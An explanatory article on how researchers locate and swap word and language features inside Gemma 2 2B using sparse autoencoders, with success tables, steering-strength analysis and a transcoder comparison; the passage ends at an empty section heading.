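# Cross-lingual steering of word meaning in multilingual language models

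## What does it mean to move a word's meaning inside a language model?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and continues text in many languages. In cross-lingual steering of word meaning, researchers ask such a model about one word and alter the numbers inside it while it processes the question, so that it answers about a different word. They then check whether the answer is still in the language the question asked for. Typically, they ask a question like "What is the French word for 'love'?" and try to get a reply like "rouge", which is French for "red". Here "love" is the prompted word, which the question asks about, and "red" is the target word, which the researchers want an answer about.

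If you only want the French for "red", asking the model for it works better than changing its internals. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for getting two of Google's Gemma 2 models to work a given concept into their replies, and written instructions beat every method that altered the models' internals. The swap is useful for testing how a model represents words. A model that translates must combine a meaning and a language somewhere, and trying to change one without changing the other shows whether the model represents them separately.

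### From a question to "amour"

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked such questions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model that anyone can download. Each prompt contained the question, an instruction to answer in at most two words, and "A:" to mark where the answer should begin.

Software splits a prompt into tokens before the network processes it. A token is the unit of text a model processes and produces, either a whole word or a piece of one. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "nuage", French for "cloud", whose first token is "nu". Experimenters who look only at the first token of an answer therefore have to make sure that no rival answer begins with the same token.

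An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the layers of the network then update these vectors one after another. In the notation of Dumas and colleagues, the vector at token position $i$ after layer $j$ is

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $f_j$ stands for whatever layer $j$ computes. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds to it. After ten layers it equals the original embedding plus ten layers' worth of additions. A researcher who adds one more term by hand is doing the same kind of thing that the layers do.

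The formula also shows that a layer working at position $i$ can draw only on that position and earlier ones. The answer has to come from the last position, the colon, which starts out with no information about love or French. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how that information reaches the colon. Each layer has two halves: attention, which carries information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each position.

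After the last layer, a final step gives every token in the vocabulary a score $s_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_m e^{s_m}$. For the French word for "love", Deng and colleagues measured 35% for "Amour" and 26% for "amour", which the model treats as separate tokens. The next most likely token was "A", at 5.7%. The model outputs one token, appends it to the text and computes the next. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They are specific to the text being processed, unlike the model's parameters, which are the same for every text and which steering does not change.

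### Changing the numbers

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. In the simplest form, a researcher picks a vector $w$, scales it by a weight $\alpha$, and adds it to the residual stream $h$, so that $h \to h + \alpha w$. One method for finding $w$, difference-in-means, takes the average activation over texts that involve a concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

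Finding good directions is harder than it sounds, because a single number inside the model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to disentangle them. It rewrites an activation as a sum

$$h \approx \sum_k a_k d_k$$

in which the $d_k$ are the entries of a large dictionary and nearly all the weights $a_k$ are zero. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild $h$ accurately while using few entries. Each entry is a feature, and a feature is often active for one recognisable kind of content, though it comes without a label. Deng and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders with 16,384 features for each layer of Gemma 2 2B.

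A researcher can then edit the weights and let the autoencoder rebuild the activation from the edited list. Ablation sets chosen features to zero, while amplification raises them above the level the prompt produces. The steering strength is the size of that increase as a fraction of the highest activation the researchers saw when they collected the features. If a feature peaked at 40, a steering strength of 0.05 adds 2. To get from "love" to "red", Deng and colleagues ablated a group of features for "love" and amplified a group for "red". The rebuilt activation only approximates the original, so a steered run also has some error unrelated to either word.

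Activation patching doesn't need a dictionary. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, copies the activation at some position and layer, and pastes it into the model's run on another prompt, which then continues from the altered state. The model produced the pasted vector itself, which is an advantage, but the patch transfers everything the vector contains, including information the researcher didn't want to move.

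Word swaps are usually scored by success rate, the share of steered runs in which the model gives an accepted word for the target meaning in the intended language. This requires a list of accepted words, since a word can have several correct translations. English "love", for example, can be a noun or a verb, so Deng and colleagues accept "amour", "aimer" and several other forms of the verb in French.

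### One meaning, or one entry per language?

Dumas and colleagues set out two hypotheses about what such edits act on. On the first, the model represents meaning and language independently, so that the vector for a word in a language splits into two parts:

$$z = z_{\text{meaning}} + z_{\text{language}}$$

In the formal version, the parts lie in subspaces at right angles to each other, so changing one leaves the other unchanged. The part $z_{\text{meaning}}$ is then a shared representation, which the model uses internally for a meaning in more than one language. The second hypothesis is that meaning and language are entangled. Under this hypothesis, the model has separate representations for "amour", "amor" and "Liebe", and no way of splitting them gives a part that means love in general.

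The second design needs more parts. For the eleven words and three languages that Deng and colleagues tested, the first needs 11 + 3 = 14 and the second needs 11 × 3 = 33. Dumas and colleagues point out that independent meanings need one decoding routine per output language, while entangled meanings need a translation routine for every pair of input and output languages. For ten languages, that means 10 routines compared with 90. These counts are only weak evidence that a model uses the first design, though, because a network with billions of parameters may have room for the second.

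Under the first hypothesis, the French prompt about "love" gives $z_{\text{love}} + z_{\text{French}}$. Replacing $z_{\text{love}}$ with $z_{\text{red}}$ gives $z_{\text{red}} + z_{\text{French}}$, which the later layers turn into "rouge". The answer stays French because the swap doesn't change $z_{\text{French}}$.

On the second hypothesis, there is no $z_{\text{red}}$ separate from a particular language to insert. If the researchers collected "red" from a prompt that asked for the Spanish word, they have the entry for "rojo", and moving it into the French run should produce "rojo", which is in the wrong language. Alternatively, the layers that produce French might be unable to use it, so the answer stays "amour", or the mixture of French and Spanish pieces might match no word and produce nonsense.

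The interpretation of "rouge" depends on which prompts supplied the features for "red". If the researchers had collected them from French prompts alone, "rouge" would fit both hypotheses, because they might simply have transferred the French entry. Deng and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping only the features of a word that appear in its Spanish, French and German prompts alike. A second problem remains because every prompt names the word in English. If a model had separate entries for English "red" and French "rouge", and a routine that led from one to the other, it would also answer "rouge" once "red" replaced "love" on the English side. Dumas and colleagues tested this version of the second hypothesis by patching from prompts in several input languages.

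A successful swap is also stronger evidence than a failed one. When Deng and colleagues made the swap, "rouge" became the model's most probable next token, which is unlikely to happen by accident. If the model had still predicted "amour", that would have been much weaker evidence for entanglement, because the prediction can also stay the same when researchers pick the wrong features or set the steering strength too low. Setting it too high can ruin the output with or without entanglement.

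### Looking alike and being used alike

Inspecting activations is easier than changing them, but it doesn't show what the model does with the information found there. Researchers can measure how similar the activations for "cat" and "chat" are, or train a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect a property from an activation. They can also use the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's activation into words as if that layer were the last one. Barez and colleagues note that this makes the readings worse, because middle layers organise information differently from the final layer.

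Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, show that activations for two languages can be very similar without any model using that similarity. They gave translations of the same sentences to an English model and a German model, which shared no parameters and had each been trained on essentially one language. They then compared the models' activations on a similarity index from 0 to 1. The pair scored 0.82, while mismatched sentences averaged 0.17 across all the language pairs they tested.

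The researchers then used this resemblance to try to change the German model's predictions. They copied the English model's activation for a country into the German model while it was completing a sentence about another country's capital, and checked whether the first country's capital became more probable. Random vectors had this effect about half the time, and the unchanged English activation did worse. When the researchers first rotated the English activation, using one rotation per layer fitted on translated sentences, the first country's capital became more probable in 85% of cases. An activation from the German model itself had this effect in 98% of cases.

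The similarity index did not detect the problem because it ignores rotation. It measures how sentences are positioned relative to one another within each model, just as two maps of a town can show the same distances even if one has north at the top and the other has it at the side. A single multilingual model could in principle store its languages as the same layout in different orientations, each usable only by that language's own later processing. The similarity scores would then be high, but the swap from "love" to "red" would fail.

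Information that a probe can read raises the same problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information that an activation represents from the information that later computation uses. To test whether information is used, they advise removing or changing it and checking whether the downstream computation changes as expected. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the distinction to amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the information a probe has found, then measure the model's behaviour. Those experiments showed that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how much the deleted information mattered to the task.

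The mismatch can go either way. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately decode the count from the positions that cover the objects, but patching those positions no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changes the answer even though probes recover little about the count.

Interventions also have limits. When researchers disable one component, later components sometimes partly compensate. Hu and colleagues stress that the measured effect therefore reflects the rest of the network's response as well as the component's own contribution. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model may be only one of several internal representations of the same concept, so a successful edit doesn't prove that researchers have found them all. Getting "rouge" from a prompt about "love"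 is thus evidence that the model can use a shared representation of "red" when it answers in French, but the model might also have a French-only representation.

### Why the answer matters

If a model shares meanings between languages, a researcher who has found the features for a topic in English text can use them to detect the topic in German text too, and to suppress it in both languages. If the model represents meanings separately in each language, the researcher has to find new features for each one, and a monitor that covers English may miss the topic elsewhere. Dumas and colleagues note that safety training on English data alone carries over to other languages, which shared representations would explain. They suggest that Western cultural biases may spread the same way.

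The question also applies to grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports tests of three grammatical phenomena, including subject-verb agreement, in fifteen languages and four models. For each phenomenon, the models used mechanisms shared across languages, and transfer was stronger between languages with more similar structures.

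Languages may also be only partly separate inside a model. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports experiments in which representations of different languages could influence one another even where they were nominally separable, and related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese kept some shared structure. An edit aimed at one language may therefore affect related languages too.

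## How are the parts that stand for "love" or for "French" found?

Researchers have to find the features that stand for "love" and "red" before they can ablate one and amplify the other. The autoencoders that Deng and colleagues used have 16,384 features for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, which gives 425,984 candidates. The researchers looked for features that become active at the same points in a prompt, grouped them, and removed each group to see how that affected the answer.

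### The prompts

The task used eleven English words: "beautiful", "cat", "dog", "fish", "good", "here", "learn", "love", "red", "run" and "you". Gemma 2 2B correctly translated all of them into Spanish, French and German without any intervention, giving 33 word-language pairs. To collect activations, the researchers gave the model three example translations followed by the word being studied. For "love" in French, the examples were "chanter" for "sing", "il" for "he" and "oiseau" for "bird", and the prompt stopped just before the French translation of "love".

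The researchers later tested their edits on questions that, unlike these prompts, had no worked examples. Features that only reflected the layout of these prompts would probably have had little effect on those questions.

The autoencoders came from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. They use a function named JumpReLU, which compares the raw value $z_k$ of each feature with a threshold $\theta_k$ learned for that feature:

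$$a_k = \begin{cases} z_k & \text{if } z_k > \theta_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature that responds only faintly to a token therefore counts as inactive. Everything that follows works on the features that clear their thresholds.

### From features to groups

At each layer, Deng and colleagues kept every feature that ranked among the five most active at any token. A 40-token prompt therefore yields at most 200 features per layer, about 1% of the dictionary.

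They then compared features in adjacent layers. If $a_t$ is the activation of one feature at token $t$, and $b_t$ is the activation of a feature in the next layer, their Pearson correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(b_t - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar b)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are averages over the prompt. The researchers linked the two features if $\rho$ was above 0.9. Suppose a prompt has four tokens and "love" is the last. A feature with activations (0, 0, 0, 12) and a feature in the next layer with (0, 0, 0, 30) have a correlation of exactly 1, because one list is a multiple of the other. If the later feature is also active at the third token, with (0, 0, 30, 30), the correlation drops to 0.58 and there is no link.

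So the links depend on where in the prompt two features are active, not on what they respond to. Two features in adjacent layers that are active only at "love" always get a link, even if one responds to affection and the other to short English words. Linking features this way takes only a handful of prompts and no labels, but a group can also include features for other things the model computes at the same token.

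Some features are active in almost any text and carry little information about a particular word. Neuronpedia, a public website that documents the features of open models, lists how often each one is active in a large body of text. The researchers removed all features active on more than 1% of tokens, along with any that had no links left. The remaining features fell into separate groups, with two features in the same group if a chain of links connects them. Links only join adjacent layers, so a chain with a gap at one layer splits in two.

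The 1% filter excludes frequently active features. Ablating these features in preliminary experiments made the model's output incoherent, so the model evidently depends on them, and some of what they do may be part of translating. The groups therefore describe what is specific to a word or a language, which is only part of what the model uses to answer.

### Choosing the groups

Most groups in a prompt should have little to do with the answer. The worked examples put "bird" and "sing" into every prompt, for instance, and their features can form groups too. To find the groups that matter, Deng and colleagues ablated them one at a time and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

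$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ before the ablation and $q_k$ is its probability afterwards. $D$ is zero if the probabilities don't change. If the only two possible tokens start at 90% and 10%, a shift to 80% and 20% gives a $D$ of about 0.04, and a reversal to 10% and 90% gives about 1.76.

For each prompt, two or three groups usually ranked far above the others. For "love", the top three groups in each language were two that stand for the word and one that stands for the language.

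A large divergence doesn't show what kind of change took place, though. Removing a group might turn "amor" into another Spanish word or into gibberish, and both could score highly. So in this study, people decided by hand what each group stands for.

The researchers first tried Neuronpedia's descriptions, which the language model GPT-4o mini had written by summarising the texts that activate each feature. These descriptions were often unreliable. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. Some groups for "beautiful" contained features described as being about Scotland, and some language groups had descriptions about programming. A keyword search for "love" or "French" would have missed many of the features that turned out to matter.

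The researchers then examined the model's output after each ablation. This had worked well on another task, in which the model gave the capital, currency or language of ten countries and a single group was usually enough. An earlier version of the study, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, covered only that task. Picking a single group per word failed for translation, so the researchers merged several groups that had a large effect and seemed relevant.

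Finally, they kept only the features that a word's merged groups had in common across the three languages:

$$C_{\text{love}} = G_{\text{love, Spanish}} \cap G_{\text{love, French}} \cap G_{\text{love, German}}$$

The result is the word component for "love". Similarly, the language component for French is the set of features that the French groups share across all eleven words.

This last step builds some language neutrality into the result. If the model has a feature for love that it uses only when answering in French, the intersection discards it, so the finished component looks neutral whether or not such features exist. Still, the three prompts did share features that affected the answer, which one would not expect if the model kept its languages fully apart. The researchers used the same kind of intersection for countries, where it hardly mattered, since the strongest group for China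 was identical whether it came from a prompt about the capital or one about the currency. A harder test for translation would be to ablate the discarded features and see whether losing those found only in the French prompt hurts the French answer more than the Spanish one.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers changed the method to suit the task. On a third task, which included giving a verb's past tense, antonym or first letter, they skipped the intersection because the groups from each prompt steered better. With only eleven words, this much freedom could make the method look more reliable than it is. Deng and colleagues think a simple rule could replace the manual choices. It would rank the groups by KL divergence, take the strongest ones that recur in every prompt for a word, and intersect them. They leave that to future work.

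### What the model answers without them

To see what the components do, the researchers ablated them while the model answered questions such as the one about the Spanish word for "love". The table lists the two most probable words or word pieces in each case, leaving out punctuation and blanks, with their probabilities in per cent.

| Question | No ablation | Without the word component | Without the language component |
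|---|---|---|---|
| "love" in Spanish | Amor 41, amor 19 | El 4.9, La 4.4 | Love 42, love 14 |
| "love" in French | Amour 35, amour 26 | Le 15, La 6.4 | Love 42, I 11 |
| "love" in German | Liebe 66, Lie 4.8 | Du 9.0, Die 4.4 | love 16, Liebe 13 |
| "red" in Spanish | rojo 38, Rojo 34 | La 3.5, El 2.8 | Red 27, red 15 |
| "red" in French | Rouge 43, rouge 31 | La 4.2, Le 2.7 | Red 36, red 19 |
| "red" in German | Rot 51, rot 28 | Sch 2.8, ge 2.5 | red 30, Red 17 |

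Without the word component, the model no longer produces the word but still uses the right language. It often begins a noun phrase with "El", "La", "Le" or "Die", all forms of "the", without a noun to complete it. No other word becomes the clear replacement. For "love" in Spanish, the five most probable tokens together had 75% of the probability before the ablation and 21% after it. In the country task, however, removing the component for China led the model to answer the question about China's capital with "Madrid" (39%) and other European capitals.

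Without the language component, the model mostly repeats the English word it was asked to translate. A later section discusses whether this means that the shared meaning is itself English. The result is less clear for German than for the other two languages. "Liebe" keeps a 13% probability after the German component is removed, and for "red" the most probable words after the English ones are Spanish "rojo" and French "rouge". Something outside the German component apparently still makes the model favor foreign words, though for "red" they are no longer German.

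These results are partly expected, because the researchers chose groups that had a large effect on the answer. But that selection didn't guarantee that the effects would separate so cleanly. Changing a component that mixed "love" with Spanish should have damaged both, and the Spanish articles would have disappeared along with "amor".

### Where the components lie

All eleven word components begin in the first layer (layer 0). The one for "love" runs through nearly the whole network, while the one for "red" is concentrated in the early and middle layers. The language components lie in the last quarter to half of the network, and none of their features comes before layer 14.

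The word components probably start early because some of their features respond to the English word itself. In the first layer, the model has done little more than look up the token. The component for "love" then contains features for the English word and perhaps also for its meaning, and ablating them all together doesn't show which ones the translation depends on. Deng and colleagues also ablated each component's features one at a time, but for words and countries they found no common pattern in which layers mattered most.

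The reason the language components start so late is less obvious. Every prompt contains the word "French", "Spanish" or "German", so the early layers must process it. Since the language components include none of that processing, they probably have more to do with producing French than with reading the instruction to use it.

Within the language components, features in earlier layers had larger effects. This can't be only because an edit at layer 14 has more layers left to spread through than an edit at layer 24, since the features for "capital", "currency" and "language" in the country task showed the opposite trend.

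### What else breaks

A component for "love" should matter when the model translates "love" but not when it names the capital of Poland. Deng and colleagues tested this by ablating the components from each task and measuring the model's accuracy on all three tasks, which was 100% before ablation. When they tested a task with its own components ablated, they excluded cases where the tested pair overlapped with the ablated one.

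| Components ablated | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Ablating translation components did not affect the other two tasks, but it made the model fail on about one in six of the other translations. The researchers attribute these failures to the similarity of the three translation tasks, whose language components share a few features. Some of the features they labelled "French" are therefore likely to have a more general role, such as translating or writing in a language other than English.

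The bottom row shows that the method doesn't always find components this specific. When the researchers ablated the components for verbs, accuracy fell by more than a quarter everywhere, including on questions about capitals and currencies.

Part of any damage could come from the error that the autoencoders introduce at every layer. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), replacing the activations at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's average prediction loss by 0.195, roughly equivalent to giving the correct next token 18% less probability each time. That autoencoder had a dictionary of 16,384 features, about 68 of them active per token. Accuracy on country facts and verbs stayed at 100% after the translation ablations, so reconstruction error alone was evidently not enough to spoil these short, easy answers.

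### One feature or a group?

Each layer has its own dictionary, so a meaning that stays in the residual stream for ten layers shows up as at least one feature in each of them. This is one obstacle to the simpler approach of finding a single feature for "love" and editing only that.

A dictionary can also divide a meaning within a single layer. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes several ways this happens. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to respond to some cases it should cover. A feature family is a set of features that tend to be active together and may represent different aspects of one concept. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who studied clusters of features that occur together in Gemma 2 2B and the older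 GPT-2 Small, argue that sparse autoencoders favour a separate feature for each thing, while the model may benefit from building meanings out of reusable parts.

Deng and colleagues tested how much a group of features adds over a single feature, but only on the country task. For each country and each type of fact, they used the single feature whose ablation had the largest effect in place of the full component. The single features made the model answer about a different country 83% of the time, compared with 96% for the full components. The rates were 83% and 93% for changing the type of fact, and 75% and 90% for changing both at once.

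The researchers conclude that the model spreads each concept over a group of features. Editing the whole group works better, but editing a single feature in a single layer produces most of the effect, which is surprisingly good for so small an edit. It is an open question whether "love" depends more on its group than "China" does. The researchers repeated only the country task on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, where the full components worked about as well.

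### A different kind of dictionary

If the components reflect how the model works, a different way of dividing up its activity should lead to similar ones. Deng and colleagues tried this with transcoders. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives, a transcoder takes the input of a layer's feed-forward network and predicts that network's output. In the version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained, the loss for an input $x$ is

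$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

where MLP is the feed-forward network, TC is the transcoder, and $z(x)$ is the list of feature activations. The first term rewards accurate imitation, and the second keeps most features inactive. In an autoencoder's loss, the first term would compare the rebuilt activation with $x$ itself.

Transcoder features are no harder to understand than autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind, without knowing which kind each was, and could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. Unlike autoencoders, transcoders show what a layer computes from its input, and so how features in one layer give rise to features in another.

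The coactivation method did much worse with transcoders than with autoencoders. The researchers found effective groups for only seven of the eleven words. On some prompts, they could ablate practically all of the most active features without changing the answer. They also had to lower the correlation threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 and skip the 1% filter. This produced very large, overlapping groups, from which they kept only the features unique to each language. Steering with these features changed the output language about 27% of the time, compared with 98% for the autoencoders.

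The researchers attribute the failure at least partly to error terms, the parts of a layer's output that the transcoder doesn't reproduce and that an ablation therefore leaves in place. The design of transcoders may also contribute. Ablating a transcoder feature removes only what one layer adds, so if several layers have already written "French" into the residual stream, their contributions remain. Ablating an autoencoder feature also removes what earlier layers put there. Because the researchers changed several settings at once, the gap between 27% and 98% can't be attributed to any one of these causes, but it does show that the method's success so far depends on the type of dictionary.

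The transcoder test was encouraging in one respect, because its groups contained the features that others had already picked by hand. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) had given Gemma 2 2B the start of a Spanish sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays and labelled the features that contributed to the next word. When they set the Spanish features to minus two times their original values, the model continued the sentence in English. The thirteen features they labelled "Spanish / non-English text" were all in layers 17 to 25, the same late part of the network where Deng and colleagues found language components. The features labelled "basketball" were spread from layer 1 to layer 21.

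## Does replacing "love" with "red" give rojo, rouge and rot?

When Deng and colleagues ablated the component for "love" and amplified the one for "red", Gemma 2 2B's most probable next token became "rojo" for a question about Spanish, "rouge" for French and "rot" for German. They tried similar swaps for every pair of their eleven words, and about three in four attempts gave an accepted answer. Changing only the language worked almost every time, while changing both the word and the language worked in just under two thirds of attempts.

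### The three tests

Eleven words and three languages make 33 questions like "What is the French word for 'love'?"

In a word swap, the answer should stay in the language the question names but translate a different word. Each question has ten possible target words, which makes 33 × 10 = 330 trials, or 30 per target word. In a language swap, the researchers leave the word unchanged and, for example, ablate the French component and amplify the Spanish one. Each question has two possible target languages, which makes 33 × 2 = 66 trials. In a double swap, they ablate both of the question's components and amplify two others. Each question has 10 × 2 = 20 possible targets, which makes 660 trials.

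The table gives the success rates in per cent, by the language of the intended answer.

| Test | Trials | Spanish | French | German | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swap | 330 | 74 | 74 | 78 | 75 |
| Language swap | 66 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Double swap | 660 | 57 | 69 | 67 | 64 |

The trials cover every swap the design allows, so nobody had to choose which word pairs to report. The language swap succeeded in 65 of 66 trials (98%), and the one failure was in a trial where French was the target language.

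### From "love" to "red"

Without any intervention, the most probable tokens in response to the question about the French word for "love" are "Amour" and "amour". After the word swap, they are "rouge" at 44% and "Rouge" at 30%. Together these make 74%, the same as for a direct question about the French word for "red". In German, the two spellings of "rot" reach 86% after the swap, compared with 79% for the direct question. The effect is weaker in Spanish, at 52% after the swap compared with 72% for the direct question.

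The less probable tokens include words for "blood". In French, "Sang" follows "rouge" and "Rouge" at 2.5%. In German, "Blut" gets 1.2%, and in Spanish, "Sang" gets 5.7%, probably as the start of "sangre". A related idea would be unlikely to appear in the right language each time if the edit had only raised the probability of a few fixed tokens for the colour. The component for "red" therefore seems to include some of what the model associates with the colour.

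For the language swap, the researchers took the same French question about "love" and replaced the French component. Replacing it with the Spanish component gave "amor" a probability of 41% and "Amor" 13%. Replacing it with the German component gave "Liebe" a probability of 68%. The German component affects more than the choice of noun, since the next most probable tokens were "die", a German word for "the", and the low opening quotation mark used in German printing.

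French is the hardest of the three to switch to. When the question asks for Spanish or German and the researchers steer the model toward French, "amour" is the most probable token, but its probability is only 14%. Part of the remaining probability goes to tokens such as "l", which may begin "l'amour". The scoring covers several tokens, so "l'amour" still counts as a success.

The next table shows the most probable token, with its probability in per cent, after each swap from "love" to "red". The diagonal cells show the word swap, and the rest show the double swap, which also changes the language.

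| The question asks for "love" in | Aiming for Spanish "red" | Aiming for French "red" | Aiming for German "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | rojo 43 | rouge 47 | rot 31 |
| French | rojo 43 | rouge 44 | rot 28 |
| German | rojo 53 | rouge 45 | rot 53 |

All nine cells have the intended word in the intended language. When asked for the German word for "love", the model can be made to answer "rojo" or "rouge", the Spanish and French words for "red".

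Changing the language also affects capitalization. "Rouge" with a capital R has a probability of 30% when the researchers change only the word in the French question, but 4.2% when they start with the German question and change the language to French as well. The prompts that supplied the language components broke off mid-sentence, where a French answer would start with a lowercase letter, so the French component may also make lowercase more likely.

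### Success by target word

"Red" is one of the easier targets. The table gives the success rates for all eleven words as percentages. Each figure for a single language in the double swap is based on 20 trials, so one trial accounts for 5 percentage points.

| Target word | Word swap | Double swap | Double, Spanish | Double, French | Double, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
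| learn | 100 | 88 | 70 | 95 | 100 |
| beautiful | 93 | 92 | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| red | 90 | 72 | 75 | 65 | 75 |
| dog | 87 | 67 | 65 | 90 | 45 |
| good | 83 | 70 | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| run | 63 | 38 | 25 | 35 | 55 |
| cat | 60 | 62 | 55 | 75 | 55 |
| you | 57 | 52 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| fish | 47 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| here | 47 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 60 |

Steering towards "love" worked in all 30 word swaps and all 60 double swaps. Steering towards "fish" worked in 14 of 30 word swaps and 6 of 60 double swaps. "Good" is the oddest case, because its double swaps worked every time in German and 18 times out of 20 in French, but only 4 times out of 20 in Spanish. This accounts for about half of Spanish's deficit. If "good" had worked as well in Spanish as in French, the Spanish average would have been 63% instead of 57%.

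The variation between words also limits how well the 75% average predicts results for other words. All 30 trials aimed at "fish" amplify the same component, so if that component is poor, all 30 results will be worse. Treating the eleven words as the sample, rather than the 330 trials, accounts for this and gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points. It would be a little over 2 if the trials were independent. Even the larger figure assumes that the eleven words are typical of English vocabulary, but they are all short, common words that the model already translated perfectly.

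### How strongly to amplify

The researchers raised the target features using steering strengths from 0.05 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05, where 1.00 adds the full peak activation seen during collection. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of these strengths.

| Steering strength | Word swap | Language swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 51 | 35 |
| 0.15 | 18 | 73 |
| 0.20 | 9 | 94 |
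| 0.25 | 3 | 98 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 98 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 98 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 82 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 48 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 14 |
| 1.00 | 3 | 2 |

The language swap works equally well at any strength from 0.25 to 0.40. The word swap has no such stable range. It works best at the lowest strength listed, and tripling that strength lowers its success rate to 18%.

It may seem strange that pushing harder towards "red" makes "red" less likely. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why this happens, using a simplified model in which each token's score depends linearly on the activation. Adding a steering vector with weight $\alpha$ then changes the score of token $k$ from $s_k$ to $s_k + \alpha m_k$, where $m_k$ measures how much the vector favours that token. Putting this into the softmax and differentiating gives

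$$\frac{d \ln p_k}{d\alpha} = m_k - \sum_j p_j m_j$$

A token's probability rises as long as its $m$, which measures how much the vector favours it, is above the probability-weighted average $m$ of all tokens. As $\alpha$ grows, probability moves to the tokens with the highest $m$, so this average rises. Eventually it exceeds the $m$ of every token except those with the very highest $m$, and the probabilities of the tokens it has passed start to fall.

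In an invented example with three tokens, "amour" starts with a score of 2, "rouge" with 0 and "sang" with −2. For each unit of $\alpha$, the steering vector adds 0, 1 and 1.5 to these scores, respectively. The probability of "rouge" is 12% without steering and rises to 51% at $\alpha = 3$. At $\alpha = 8$ it falls back to 12%, because "sang" now has a probability of 88%.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens have a single peak of this kind, and that the tokens one is steering towards peak later than the others. Between these peaks there is a range in which steering works and the output is still varied enough to be usable. They confirmed the pattern on eleven real language models. Their proof covers difference-in-means vectors, but Deng and colleagues edited autoencoder features in many layers at once. The proof therefore explains the shape of the curves but doesn't predict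 where they peak.

The peak also depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every prompt. Deng and colleagues used 0.05 for all 330 word swaps, but a different strength might work better for "fish". On the verb task, they tried a separate strength for each kind of change. This raised the success rate for switching the task to capitalisation from 31% to 50%, but made no difference to swaps of the verb itself.

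The steps of 0.05 were probably too coarse for word swaps. The researchers ran double swaps with a word strength of zero, ablating the prompted word without amplifying another, and these gave the target word about 1% of the time. The best setting could lie anywhere between zero and 0.10, and they tested only one point between those values. A finer search might well have found a success rate above 75%.

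It is less clear why words need so much less amplification than languages. Depth may be part of the reason. Word components start in the first layer and language components start no earlier than layer 14, so a word edit has more layers in which to spread. The researchers also repeat the edit in each layer that contains part of the word component. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because most country components also start in the first layer, and swapping countries worked best at 0.10 and still succeeded 84% of the time at 0.15.

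Other researchers have also found that the output language is easy to change. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited one autoencoder feature in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B. They ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the model to find the features that differed most between the two languages. Then they gave the model English text to continue and added the average difference to one of those features. The continuation switched to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French in up to 90% of cases.

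This strength comes from the data, so nobody had to tune it for success, although "up to" means that 90% is the best result among several settings. For the language swap, Chou and colleagues used a language classifier on passages of up to 50 tokens and measured separately how well the meaning survived. Their model's Spanish continuation of "Artificial intelligence is important because" describes artificial intelligence as the intelligence that human beings have, which is fluent but irrelevant. Deng and colleagues required both the right word and the right language, but only in a very short answer.

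That trade-off between language and content depends on the steering strength. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 4B, a newer model, intermediate strengths gave the best balance between switching the language and preserving translation quality, measured by overlap with a reference translation.

### Changing both at once

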